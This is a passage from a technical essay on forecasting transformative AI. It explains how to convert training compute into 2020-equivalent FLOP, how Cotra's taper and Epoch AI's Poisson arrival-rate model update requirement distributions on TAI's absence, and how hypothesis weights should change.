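*C* is the physical FLOP of the run, *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency, and *n* is the number of years between 2020 and the methods used. The 30% a year in Cotra's model makes *g* equal to 1.3, and the 200% that Astral Codex Ten reports makes it 3. Suppose a developer carries out a run of 5e26 FLOP with the methods of late 2026:

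| Yearly gain (*g*) | Factor over six years | 5e26 FLOP in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (Cotra) | 4.8 | 2.4e27 |
| 2 (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 64 | 3.2e28 |
| 3 (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 729 | 3.6e29 |
| 6 (high end of the range) | 47,000 | 2.3e31 |

Replacing Cotra's rate with the central estimate raises the threshold from 2.4e27 to 3.6e29, a factor of about 150, or 2.2 OOMs. At the lower figure, present capacity is about 0.6 OOMs below the lifetime hypothesis's adjusted median of 1e28 and more than 3.5 OOMs below the short-horizon median of 1e31. At the higher figure, it is well above the lifetime median and less than 1.5 OOMs below the short-horizon median. The two outer rates, which come from Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval, give thresholds almost three OOMs apart, although these extremes assume that the rate was equally low or equally high in all six years.

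The value of *n* should match the date of the methods. Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, so with five years of progress at the threefold rate, its run was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. A run of 1e26 FLOP with 2026 methods is equivalent to 7e28. Grok 4's run was five times larger in physical FLOP but less than twice as large in 2020 terms. A forecaster who picks the largest run by physical FLOP and then converts it may therefore miss the run that is largest in 2020 terms.

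### Where Cotra's rate came from

In a passage reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The best network of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six networks they tested, the compute required halved about every 16 months.

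She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on those narrow benchmarks, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task, which might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

Her adjustment accounts for less than a third of the error. If she had kept the 16-month halving time, the gain over six years would have been 23-fold instead of 4.8-fold, which would have removed 0.7 of the 2.2 OOMs of error. The other 1.5 OOMs come from the difference between AlexNet and frontier AI. By 2019, matching AlexNet had become an easy task, one where researchers had already made the simple improvements. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between such tasks and hard ones.

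Cotra also capped total algorithmic improvement by 2100 at two OOMs for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses and at five for evolution. A factor of 729 is already 2.9 OOMs, so anyone who puts the faster rate into her model also has to raise the two-OOM cap, or the model will limit the gain to a factor of 100.

Her reason for caution still has some merit. The threefold rate describes progress on language models, and the methods behind it may help less with whatever TAI needs. The absence of TAI so far is also slight evidence that useful progress has been slower. A forecaster who takes these doubts seriously might use a twofold rate, which lowers the threshold from 3.6e29 by about one OOM and still leaves it more than an OOM above Cotra's.

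### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, but some improvements may save more at larger scales. Suppose, hypothetically, that the total gain since 2020 is a factor of 729 for a run of 5e26 FLOP and doubles with each further OOM. The gain would then be about 365 at 5e25 FLOP and 1,460 at 5e27. Those two runs are two OOMs apart in physical FLOP but would be 2.6 OOMs apart in 2020 terms, so a forecaster would need a separate conversion factor for each capacity figure.

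Small experiments would also underestimate the gain if it grew with scale. For example, if the gain doubled with every order of magnitude from 5e20 upwards, the gain measured at 5e20 would be a factor of about 11, and the gain at 5e26 would be 64 times larger.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 volunteers competing to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain from 82 improvements. That is nearly sixfold a year if it took two years, much faster than the AlexNet figure and faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. But the contest measures time on fixed hardware. A change that keeps the chips busier saves time without saving any FLOP, so it doesn't belong in a conversion between FLOP figures. The records also don't show which of the 82 improvements would still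 help in a frontier run.

No experiment can test the conversion at full scale. Saying that a 2026 run is worth 3.6e29 FLOP in 2020 terms means that a run of that size with 2020 methods would produce an equally good model, and nobody can afford such a run. If the old methods would have stopped improving at some point before 3.6e29, no amount of 2020 compute would match today's models. Similarly, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) says that effective compute is more confusing to reason about if larger pretraining runs no longer bring the expected gains. It also gives a guess that progress measured by prediction alone had recently been somewhat slower than threefold, partly because companies had turned to reinforcement learning and better data.

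### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that might have settled how fast pretraining is improving. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a 2026 model that produced major mathematical results scored about 0.76. Cotra, by then at the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed the figures with colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster.

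Only the part of the acceleration due to better methods belongs in *g*. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in both research and compute, and the physical FLOP of a run already includes the compute, so we can't conclude that algorithms are improving seven times faster.

Converting a fall in loss into a multiple of compute also requires knowing the lowest loss that any model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable. Under a standard scaling law, going from loss *L*₁ to loss *L*₂ multiplies effective compute by

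$$\left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/a}$$

where *E* is the floor and *a* describes how quickly loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its data. With an invented *a* of 0.1, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to 11 times more effective compute if the floor is 0.2, 33 times if it is 0.4, and about 750 times if it is 0.6. If the later model also used ten times as much physical compute, better methods contributed a factor of 1.1, 3.3 or 75.

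The data are open to some doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, though OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning entirely, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in a reply to OpenAI (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives Kaplan's figures, which set loss beside a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

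| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Judged by loss, o3 represents almost no more effective compute than GPT-4o and less than GPT-4.5, but it is ahead of both when judged by capability. Capability is the more relevant measure for a forecast of TAI. Capability indexes don't show the break that appears in the loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

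McCandlish's disclosure is also evidence of rapid progress. If a 2026 Claude model outperforms Grok 4 and used less than a fifth as much compute than Grok 4 did, efficiency rose more than fivefold in little over a year. Part of that gain may be a difference between companies, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

A forecaster can account for a recent acceleration by multiplying each year's gain separately instead of using one rate throughout. Five years of threefold growth and one of tenfold growth multiply capacity by 2,430 instead of 729, bringing it to 1.2e30 instead of 3.6e29. The difference is half an OOM, so even a large acceleration in 2026 affects the threshold less than the choice between Cotra's rate and Epoch AI's for the whole period.

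### Mixing units

The conversion can go in either direction. A forecaster can express today's compute in 2020 terms or restate the requirement for 2026 algorithms, but has to do one or the other, and only once. With a requirement of 1e31 for 2020 algorithms, a run of 5e26 and a factor of 729, the possible combinations are:

| Comparison | Requirement | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in 2020 terms | 1e31 | 3.6e29 | 1.4 OOMs short |
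| Both in 2026 terms | 1.4e28 | 5e26 | 1.4 OOMs short |
| No conversion | 1e31 | 5e26 | 4.3 OOMs short |
| Converted twice | 1.4e28 | 3.6e29 | 1.4 OOMs past the requirement |

The first two rows agree, as they should. Without the conversion, a forecaster would leave untouched almost three OOMs of the distribution that developers have already reached. Converting twice would make a requirement that is still out of reach look like one developers passed long ago, so the update would wrongly remove most of its probability.

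Readers can check a published forecast by finding the year attached to its requirement distribution. If the requirement is for 2020 algorithms and the capacity figure matches the size of an actual training run, such as 5e26 FLOP, the forecaster has probably skipped the conversion to 2020-equivalent FLOP. If the distribution moves down over time because algorithms improve, the capacity should be in physical FLOP, and a figure like 1e29 in 2026 suggests that the forecaster has counted algorithmic progress twice. "Effective compute" is ambiguous without a base year, since the same run is worth 3.6e29 FLOP measured from 2020 but 1.4e28 measured from 2023.

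## Cutting off or tapering the distribution by hand

After putting the requirement and present capacity in the same units, a forecaster has to decide how much probability to remove at each amount of compute. Cotra did this by hand in 2020. She ruled out every requirement below one amount, changed nothing above a higher amount, and drew a straight line between the two.

### The multiplier

Let *x* be the base-10 logarithm of the required FLOP, so that *x* = 23 means 1e23. Cotra's procedure multiplies the probability at each *x* by

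$$m(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < 23 \\ (x-23)/4 & 23 \le x \le 27 \\ 1 & x > 27 \end{cases}$$

In a footnote she explains that she assumed perfect evidence against amounts below 1e23 and none against amounts above 1e27, and "interpolated log-linearly" between them. "Log-linear" can also mean that the logarithm of the multiplier follows a straight line, but the multiplier starts at zero, which has no logarithm. The multiplier itself must therefore be linear in *x*, rising by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in the requirement.

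The forecaster then renormalises, dividing each product by their sum:

$$Z = \sum_{x} P(x)\,m(x)$$

The forecaster keeps a share *Z* of the distribution and removes the remaining 1 − *Z*. The multiplier *m*(*x*) replaces *L*, so 1 − *m*(*x*) is the probability that TAI would already exist if the requirement were *x*. Cotra describes the procedure as a loose approximation to a Bayesian update.

Uncertainty about where to make a hard cut can produce the same line. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is some threshold *t* such that companies would certainly have built TAI by now if it needed less than *t*, and certainly wouldn't have if it needed more. If the forecaster knew *t*, a hard cut there would be right. But suppose they think *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 23 and 27. The likelihood of non-arrival for a requirement of *x* is then the probability that *t* is below *x*, which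 rises in a straight line from 0 at 23 to 1 at 27. Cotra doesn't argue for her taper in this way, but a forecaster can conveniently design one by choosing a probability distribution for *t* and using its cumulative probability as the multiplier. A forecaster who thinks *t* is probably close to 25 gets an S-shaped curve that is steepest there.

The multiplier applies to the compute requirement with 2020 algorithms, before any allowance for later progress. For example, a requirement of 1e24 FLOP in 2020 has a multiplier of 0.25, and it should keep that multiplier if better algorithms later reduce the requirement to 1e22 FLOP. A forecaster who shifted the distribution first and then applied the 2020 taper would wrongly set the multiplier to zero.

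### The endpoints in dollars

The lower endpoint is the amount of compute used in AlphaStar's training run, which cost about $1 million. The upper endpoint is roughly the amount $30 billion could have bought in 2020, the price at which Cotra was indifferent about whether TAI would already have happened.

Cotra's price of $2.25 million for 2.7e23 FLOP is 1.2e17 FLOP per dollar. At that price, $30 billion buys 3.6e27 FLOP, about half an order of magnitude more than 1e27, which costs only about $8 billion. The discrepancy makes little difference, because extending the taper to 3.6e27 would lower the multiplier at 1e25 from 0.50 to 0.44.

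| Requirement (FLOP) | Approximate cost in 2020 | Multiplier | Implied probability that TAI would already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | $0.8 million | 0 | 100% |
| 1e24 | $8 million | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1e25 | $80 million | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1e26 | $800 million | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1e27 | $8 billion | 1 | 0% |

The last column can be used to check a taper against what the forecaster believes. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said that a lot of people have a billion dollars lying around, so if TAI cost that much she would have expected it to have happened. Expecting something means giving it a probability above 50%, so her statement implies a multiplier below 0.5 at $1 billion. Her line has a multiplier of 0.77 there, so it removes less probability than her statement justifies.

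Her indifference at $30 billion is also ambiguous. If she meant that TAI was as likely as not to exist at that price, the multiplier there should be 0.5 and the taper should continue to higher amounts. If she meant that TAI's absence is no evidence for or against a requirement that expensive, the multiplier should be 1. The second reading fits Cotra's report, where she assumes the market argument isn't particularly strong evidence against amounts above 1e27.

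### How much probability the taper removed

The taper removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's. The other hypotheses each lost less than 5%. The lifetime hypothesis lost the most because its median was 1e27, the top of the taper, so the taper applied to half of its probability. A total loss of 30% means the taper multiplied that half by 0.4 on average.

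The combined distribution lost much less. With Cotra's final weights as an approximation, the lifetime hypothesis accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the loss (30% of 5%) and the short-horizon hypothesis for 2 points (10% of 20%). The remaining hypotheses add at most 3.3 points, so the total is between 3.5 and 7 points. The short-horizon hypothesis contributes more than the lifetime hypothesis because its weight is four times as large, although the taper affected it less.

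Removing a few per cent of the probability hardly affects the median, but it greatly changed Cotra's near-term forecast. In 2021 she told Filan that her model gave about a 3% chance of transformative AI within five years. The model assumed that a developer would already spend $1 billion on a run, enough for about 1.2e26 FLOP at 2020 prices. With more spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms, the budget would pass 1e27 FLOP in 2020 terms well within five years. The taper removed probability only below 1e27, so putting it back would have at least doubled the 3%.

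The people who expected TAI within about five years were therefore right that the update mattered a great deal for their view. But the update was not the main reason Cotra's forecast was late. According to Astral Codex Ten, her analysis gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026. When John Crox, who reviewed a 2023 successor to her model, put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into it, its date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. The taper affected too little of the distribution for any change to it to have moved the date by 13 years.

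### A hard cut at 1e23 or 1e27

A forecaster who wants a single threshold could set it at either end of Cotra's range. Two invented hypotheses show how the results compare. Hypothesis A has substantial probability on amounts of compute that were affordable in 2020, and hypothesis B has little.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e23 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
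| 1e23 to 1e25 | 10% | 2% | 0.25 |
| 1e25 to 1e27 | 20% | 8% | 0.75 |
| Above 1e27 | 60% | 90% | 1 |

The multiplier rises from 0 to 0.5 across the second row and from 0.5 to 1 across the third, so its averages are 0.25 and 0.75 if the probability is spread evenly within each row. Under the taper, A keeps

$$0.10 \times 0 + 0.10 \times 0.25 + 0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.60 \times 1 = 0.775$$

or 77.5% of its probability. The same sum for B gives 96.5%. After renormalisation, hypothesis A looks like this:

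| Requirement (FLOP) | Before | Cut at 1e23 | Taper | Cut at 1e27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e23 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1e23 to 1e25 | 10% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 1e25 to 1e27 | 20% | 22.2% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Above 1e27 | 60% | 66.7% | 77.4% | 100% |

The cut at 1e23 makes a requirement between 1e23 and 1e25 slightly more likely than before. That is hard to defend, because in 2020 a run in this range cost between $1 million and $80 million, which many companies could have paid. If the absence of TAI counts against a requirement of 9e22, it must also count against one of 2e23.

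The cut at 1e27 removes too much. It rules out a requirement of 6e26, even though nobody had spent anything close to the roughly $5 billion that such a run would have cost in 2020, and a company would have needed a strong reason to try. It would also have removed half of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, because the median was 1e27. A cut at 1e23 removes about 13% if the lifetime distribution is approximated by a bell curve in *x*, with its median at 27 and its width chosen so that the taper removes 30%.

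If the forecaster wants only one threshold, the middle of the range works better than either end. A cut at 1e25 leaves A with 80% of its probability and B with 98%, close to the 77.5% and 96.5% they keep under the taper. It still gets the low end wrong, since A has no probability between 1e23 and 1e25, compared with 3.2% under the taper, and 25% between 1e25 and 1e27, compared with 19.4%. So a cut in the middle may be good enough for comparing hypotheses, but it isn't good enough for estimating the chance that TAI is already affordable.

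### Why the hypothesis weights change too

The update changes how much the forecaster should believe each hypothesis, as well as the distribution within each one. Before checking whether TAI exists, someone who accepts A and the taper should assign a probability of 77.5% to its absence, while someone who accepts B should assign 96.5%. TAI does not exist, and this was more likely under B, so the forecaster should shift some probability from A to B.

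The mathematics is the same as before. If *w*ₕ is the weight of hypothesis *h* and *Z*ₕ is the share of its probability that it keeps, then

$$w'_h = \frac{w_h Z_h}{\sum_k w_k Z_k}$$

If A and B start with equal weights, A's weight falls to 0.775 / (0.775 + 0.965), or about 44.5%, and B's rises to about 55.5%. Cotra states the general principle that the more probability a hypothesis had assigned to amounts that the evidence counts against, the less credible it is overall.

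These two changes are parts of a single update, which a forecaster can also calculate by mixing the hypotheses first. An equal mixture of A and B has 5%, 6%, 14% and 75% in the four rows. Multiplying these by 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 gives 0, 1.5, 10.5 and 75, which add up to 87. Dividing each result by 87 gives 0%, 1.7%, 12.1% and 86.2%. Updating A and B separately and then combining them with the new weights gives the same figures. Mixing first is safer because the forecaster doesn't have to remember to update the weights.

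### Leaving the weights alone

An easy mistake is to renormalise each hypothesis separately and then combine them with the old weights. In the example, that puts 14.7% of the combined distribution below 1e27 instead of the correct 13.8%. The error is small because A and B lost fairly similar amounts of probability.

The change in the hypotheses' weights is much larger if one of them puts most of its probability on TAI needing little compute. For example, a stricter lifetime hypothesis might have its median at 1e24 FLOP, the computation of one human lifetime, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Under Cotra's taper, it keeps about 27% of its probability. If it started with the same weight as a hypothesis that lost nothing, its weight should fall from 50% to 21%. A forecaster who only renormalised would leave it at 50%, ignoring the evidence against a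 hypothesis under which TAI would probably have arrived already.

This mistake is easy to miss in plots. Cotra warns that her plotting software rescales every histogram to an area of 1, so her charts don't show the lost probability. When the taper cut away the low end of the lifetime distribution, the curve became narrower, and it also became taller because dividing by 0.7 raises it by 43% at every point above 1e27. A reader who compared the charts from before and after might conclude that the evidence had favoured the lifetime hypothesis, when it had counted against that hypothesis more than any other.

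One remedy is to draw each curve without rescaling it, so that its area equals its weight times the share of it that remains. Cotra did something similar in her chart of the combined distribution. She gave 10% to the possibility that all six hypotheses are too low, and represented it with a dummy distribution at an arbitrary location. The dummy doesn't affect her forecast of dates. She included it to keep the six hypotheses at 90% of the total area, because the software would otherwise have stretched them to fill all of it.

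### Counting non-arrival twice

The opposite mistake is to reduce a weight that already accounts for the absence of TAI. Cotra's published weights account for it, since her first reason for giving the lifetime hypothesis only 5% is the efficient-markets argument. These weights therefore belong with the tapered distributions. If a forecaster attached them to the original distributions and then tapered the mixture, the same evidence would reduce the low hypotheses twice.

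To try a different taper, the forecaster first has to recover the pre-update weights by dividing each published weight by the share that the hypothesis kept, then rescaling. The table uses shares of 70% for the lifetime hypothesis, 90% for the short-horizon hypothesis and, for simplicity, 100% for everything else. This assumes that Cotra's published weights include exactly the reduction her taper implies.

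| | Lifetime | Short-horizon | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the update (recovered) | 6.8% | 21.3% | 71.9% |
| Published weight | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| After applying the taper a second time | 3.6% | 18.7% | 77.7% |

Forecasters can make the same mistake with their own figures. A forecaster may dismiss the lifetime hypothesis because "we would have TAI by now", give it a low weight, and then taper the distribution for the same reason. It helps to ask what weight the hypothesis would deserve if you knew everything about brains and machine learning but had not heard whether anyone had built TAI. That weight can be updated on the absence of TAI, but a weight that already feels low because TAI is absent should be left as it is.

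Separate evidence can justify lowering the weight further. Cotra's other reason for the low weight is that models learn less efficiently than people. But she already cited this inefficiency as one reason to place the hypothesis's median three orders of magnitude above its anchor. The inefficiency is not much of a reason to lower the weight as well if that shift already accounts for it.

### Where the 5% came from

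Cotra set her final weights by judgment, not with the formula, and described them as rough. She mentions "almost a factor of ~2 update" against the lifetime hypothesis from the market argument, but a 30% loss gives a factor of only about 1.4 (1/0.7) relative to a hypothesis that lost nothing. A factor of two would need a 50% loss, which a hard cut at 1e27 would have produced.

The difference changes the lifetime hypothesis's final weight by one or two percentage points. If the hypothesis started at 7%, a factor of 1.4 reduces it to about 5%, and a factor of two reduces it to 3.6%. The starting weight matters more. Cotra told Filan that, as a check, she first gave all the hypotheses equal weight. With 10% set aside for requirements above all six, each would have had 15%. The taper would then reduce the lifetime hypothesis to about 11%, again ignoring the small losses elsewhere. Reaching 5%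 from there requires reducing its odds by a further factor of about 2.4, so by any reasonable division the taper accounts for less than half of the total reduction.

The rest came from her view of machine learning. She thought the lifetime hypothesis would require a major departure from how the field works, and that there was little time for one to happen. Some people had argued to her that a model learning the whole task of being human would be different, because it would have the right curriculum and would at some point begin to learn more efficiently than its training method does. She wasn't convinced, though she gave their judgment some weight.

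These choices have little effect on long-range forecasts. Cotra found that equal weights gave a similar probability of TAI within 30 years. The probabilities for five and ten years were quite different, though, and they depend most on the low end of the distribution, which the taper also changes. Most of the criticism she received was about the weights and came from people who thought that the lifetime hypothesis would work or that nothing below the evolution hypothesis would.

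### Changing the shape

The market argument implies only that the evidence gets weaker as the price rises, not that it does so in a straight line. Squaring Cotra's multiplier, for example, would keep the same endpoints but remove more between them. At $1 billion, the multiplier would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is closer to what she told Filan but still above 0.5. Epoch AI's later model replaces the hand-drawn line with a calculation based on how long developers have had each amount of compute.

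A second change is to replace the zero at the bottom with a small positive number. Cotra wrote that the probability below 1e23 should be "~0", but her formula makes it exactly zero. The forecaster can remove the zero by allowing, as before, for a probability *v* that the market argument is worthless. The share that a hypothesis keeps is then *v* + (1 − *v*)*Z*, so the forecaster can adjust *Z* without going through the distribution again. With *v* at 10%, hypothesis A keeps 79.8% of its probability instead of 77.5%, and 1.3% of what it keeps is below 1e23.

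| Multiplier | A keeps | B keeps | A's weight, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 1e23 | 90% | 100% | 47.4% |
| Taper with a 10% chance that the argument is worthless | 79.8% | 96.9% | 45.2% |
| Cut at 1e25 | 80% | 98% | 44.9% |
| Cotra's taper | 77.5% | 96.5% | 44.5% |
| Cotra's taper, squared | 72.5% | 94.8% | 43.3% |
| Cut at 1e27 | 60% | 90% | 40% |

A's weight varies by less than two percentage points across the four middle rows, so the exact shape hardly matters for choosing between hypotheses. It matters more for the probability of a particular low requirement. Within A, Cotra's taper leaves 3.2% of the probability between 1e23 and 1e25, and the squared version leaves 1.1%.

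All these versions apply the same multiplier to every hypothesis, as Cotra did, and that choice can matter more than the shape. Suppose hypothesis A depends on a learning method that nobody had found. The absence of TAI is then weaker evidence against A, so the forecaster gives it multipliers of 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1 in the four rows. A keeps 92% of its probability, and its weight against B falls only from 50% to 48.8%.

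With separate multipliers, the forecaster can no longer mix the hypotheses first and update once. The forecaster can also more easily protect a favourite hypothesis by claiming that nobody has really tested it.

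## Letting the time spent at each level of compute set the update

Cotra chose the two ends of her taper and drew a line between them. For its 2023 Direct Approach forecast, Epoch AI calculated the reduction from the number of years developers had spent at each level of compute without producing TAI. With this method, a forecaster doesn't have to pick a threshold, but does have to assume how the yearly chance of TAI depends on compute.

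### Requirements from a scaling law

The Direct Approach starts from a scaling law instead of biological anchors. DeepMind researchers measured the law in 2022, and it predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a human expert's. The closer the model's loss is to its floor, the more text the judge needs. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if a judge still couldn't tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model is at least as competent as the scientist. A model that competent could automate science, which would probably be transformative.

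The compute requirement depends on two guesses. Epoch AI puts the length of text at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 80% confidence, and supposes that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical one. The requirement is very sensitive to both numbers. At the scaling law's central values, the gap between the loss and its floor is proportional to compute to the power of −0.154, so fooling a judge over ten times as much text takes about three million times as much compute. The range of text lengths alone spreads the requirement over 13 OOMs.

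A distribution that wide extends well below 1e25 FLOP, which is roughly the size of the largest training run in early 2023. The requirement is measured in effective FLOP, with 2023 as the base year.

### TAI as a random arrival

Barnett and Besiroglu considered cutting the distribution off at 1e25 FLOP but disliked that the probability density would jump from zero to a substantial value there. They also thought that most people who saw 1e25 FLOP fall far short of TAI would want to lower the probability of amounts slightly above it. They knew of no principled way to do this, so they treated the arrival of TAI as a Poisson process.

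A Poisson process is a model of events that happen at random at some average rate. If the rate is λ per year, the probability of no event in *t* years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. At one event a year, for example, the chance of a year without any is 37%, and the chance of two such years in a row is 14%. In the Direct Approach, the rate depends on the compute *C* of the largest run so far and on the requirement *R*:

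$$\lambda = \left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^{0.3}$$

When *C* equals *R*, the rate is one per year. Every tenfold increase in compute doubles the rate, because 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2. A run a hundred times smaller than *R* gives a rate of about 0.25 per year, and a run a hundred times larger gives about 4 per year, or an average wait of three months.

Epoch AI simplifies the history of AI to eight years at 1e17 FLOP, two years at 1e23 and one year at 1e25. TAI is absent today only if it failed to arrive in all three periods, so we multiply their probabilities, which means adding the exponents:

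$$L(R) = \exp\left[-\sum_i t_i \left(\frac{C_i}{R}\right)^{0.3}\right]$$

Epoch AI describes the calculation in a footnote without writing out this formula, which is the most direct reading of the description. For a requirement of 1e25 FLOP, the sum is

$$8 \times 10^{-2.4} + 2 \times 10^{-0.6} + 1 \times 1 = 0.03 + 0.50 + 1 = 1.53$$

and *L* is $e^{-1.53}$, or 22%. The single year at 1e25 accounts for about two thirds of the sum, and the eight years at 1e17 for almost none of it.

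| Requirement (FLOP) | Expected arrivals so far | *L* | Hard cut at 1e25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1e24 | 3.1 | 5% | 0% |
| 1e25 | 1.5 | 22% | changes here |
| 1e26 | 0.77 | 46% | 100% |
| 1e27 | 0.39 | 68% | 100% |
| 1e28 | 0.19 | 82% | 100% |
| 1e30 | 0.05 | 95% | 100% |

The two methods nearly agree below 1e23 and above 1e30 but differ widely near 1e25. The hard cut eliminates a requirement of 9e24 and leaves one of 1.1e25 unchanged, whereas the arrival-rate model gives them likelihoods of 21% and 23%.

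The 0.2% at the top of the table is too low. The earlier list of questions led to a likelihood of 0.25 for an amount of compute that developers had used for most of a decade, and the Poisson formula leaves out the doubts behind that figure. Allowing, as before, for a 20% chance that the absence of TAI carries no information raises the likelihood from 0.2% to 20% at 1e23, and from 68% to 74% at 1e27.

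The simplified history also affects the result. If the 11 years end in 2023, the period at 1e23 begins in 2020, but DeepMind passed that amount in 2017. Counting those three years at 1e23 instead of 1e17 lowers *L* for a requirement of 1e25 from 22% to 10%. But the requirement assumes 2023 algorithms, and the earlier runs used worse ones. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 1e23 FLOP in 2021 was equivalent to only about 1e22 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Converting the earlier runs this way, with Epoch AI's original dates, raises *L* to 28%.

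### Choosing the exponent

The exponent of 0.3 doesn't come from data. Barnett and Besiroglu call it a free parameter that sets how smooth the update is, and Epoch AI fixes it at 0.3 because it "merely determines the smoothing". That undersells it, as the likelihoods for other exponents show:

| Requirement (FLOP) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 0.4% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
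| 1e25 | 3% | 22% | 32% | 36% |
| 1e27 | 11% | 68% | 93% | 99% |
| 1e30 | 33% | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1e35 | 70% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A large exponent makes the update sharper, because runs below the requirement have almost no chance of producing TAI and runs above it are almost certain to. In the limit, the model becomes the hard cut at 1e25. A small exponent spreads the update to higher requirements. At 0.1, even a requirement of 1e30 loses two thirds of its probability before renormalisation. At zero, the rate would be one a year whatever the compute, so every requirement would have the same tiny likelihood and renormalisation would restore the original distribution.

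One way to choose the exponent is to consider how likely a year of runs at a hundredth of the required compute would be to produce TAI. The chance is 47% with an exponent of 0.1, 22% with 0.3, 6% with 0.6 and 1% with 1. A larger exponent would suit anyone who thinks 22% is too high. There is some reason to think so, because with 0.3 the chance falls very slowly as runs get smaller. If TAI required 1e25 FLOP, a year of runs of 1e19 FLOP, ten thousand times less than AlphaStar used, would still have a 1.6% chance of producing it.

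### Years at the same compute

A hard cut at the largest run moves only when somebody trains a larger one. In the arrival-rate model, every further year without TAI counts, even if compute doesn't grow. Suppose the largest run had stayed at 1e25 FLOP for five years after 2023:

| Requirement (FLOP) | *L* in 2023 | *L* after five more years at 1e25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 1e27 | 68% | 19% |
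| 1e30 | 95% | 81% |

Letting the time spent at each level of compute set the update is an advantage over both the hard cut and Cotra's taper, and it is consistent with the two to five years that her requirement allows. In the Poisson model, a field whose largest training run equals the requirement has an 86% chance of producing TAI within two years and a 99% chance within five.

The model treats all years at a given level of compute as equally informative, though. A year in which one company trains one large model counts as much as a year in which twenty companies try twenty different approaches. The fifth year of failure also counts as much as the first, although it is much weaker evidence if everyone has spent those years training the same kind of model.

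### A scale instead of a minimum

In Cotra's model, the requirement is a minimum, so any smaller run fails. In the Direct Approach, *R* is the amount of compute at which TAI would take about a year to arrive on average, and it can arrive with less. So *L* is only 68% for a requirement of 1e27, even though that is a hundred times more than the largest run in Epoch AI's sequence.

A forecaster therefore can't simply apply these likelihoods to Cotra's distribution. Doing so would cut the probability of a 1e27 minimum by a third because of runs that could not have succeeded if that were the minimum. There may be good reasons to doubt amounts just above the largest run, such as how far the resulting system's abilities fall short of TAI, but that is evidence about what the system can do and needs a separate argument. A sudden jump in a distribution can also be justified, as it was at the edge of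 the Flight 447 analysts' 40-mile circle.

After multiplying by the likelihood, Barnett and Besiroglu calculate the probability that TAI would arrive within one year at each amount of compute under the updated model, and they use the resulting curve as the new distribution. This mixes uncertainty about the requirement with randomness in the arrival process. Even if we knew that *R* was exactly 1e27, the curve would reach 10% at about 6e23 FLOP and 90% at about 1.6e28, a spread of four and a half OOMs.

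In the forecast of dates, however, the requirement becomes a minimum again. Epoch AI draws a compute requirement from the updated distribution and counts TAI as achieved once effective compute exceeds it. Past years at constant compute still count as evidence against low requirements. But if effective compute stopped growing, the forecast would give TAI no chance of arriving in any later year, even though the Poisson process implies some chance every year.

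### Shrinking the requirements by 5/7

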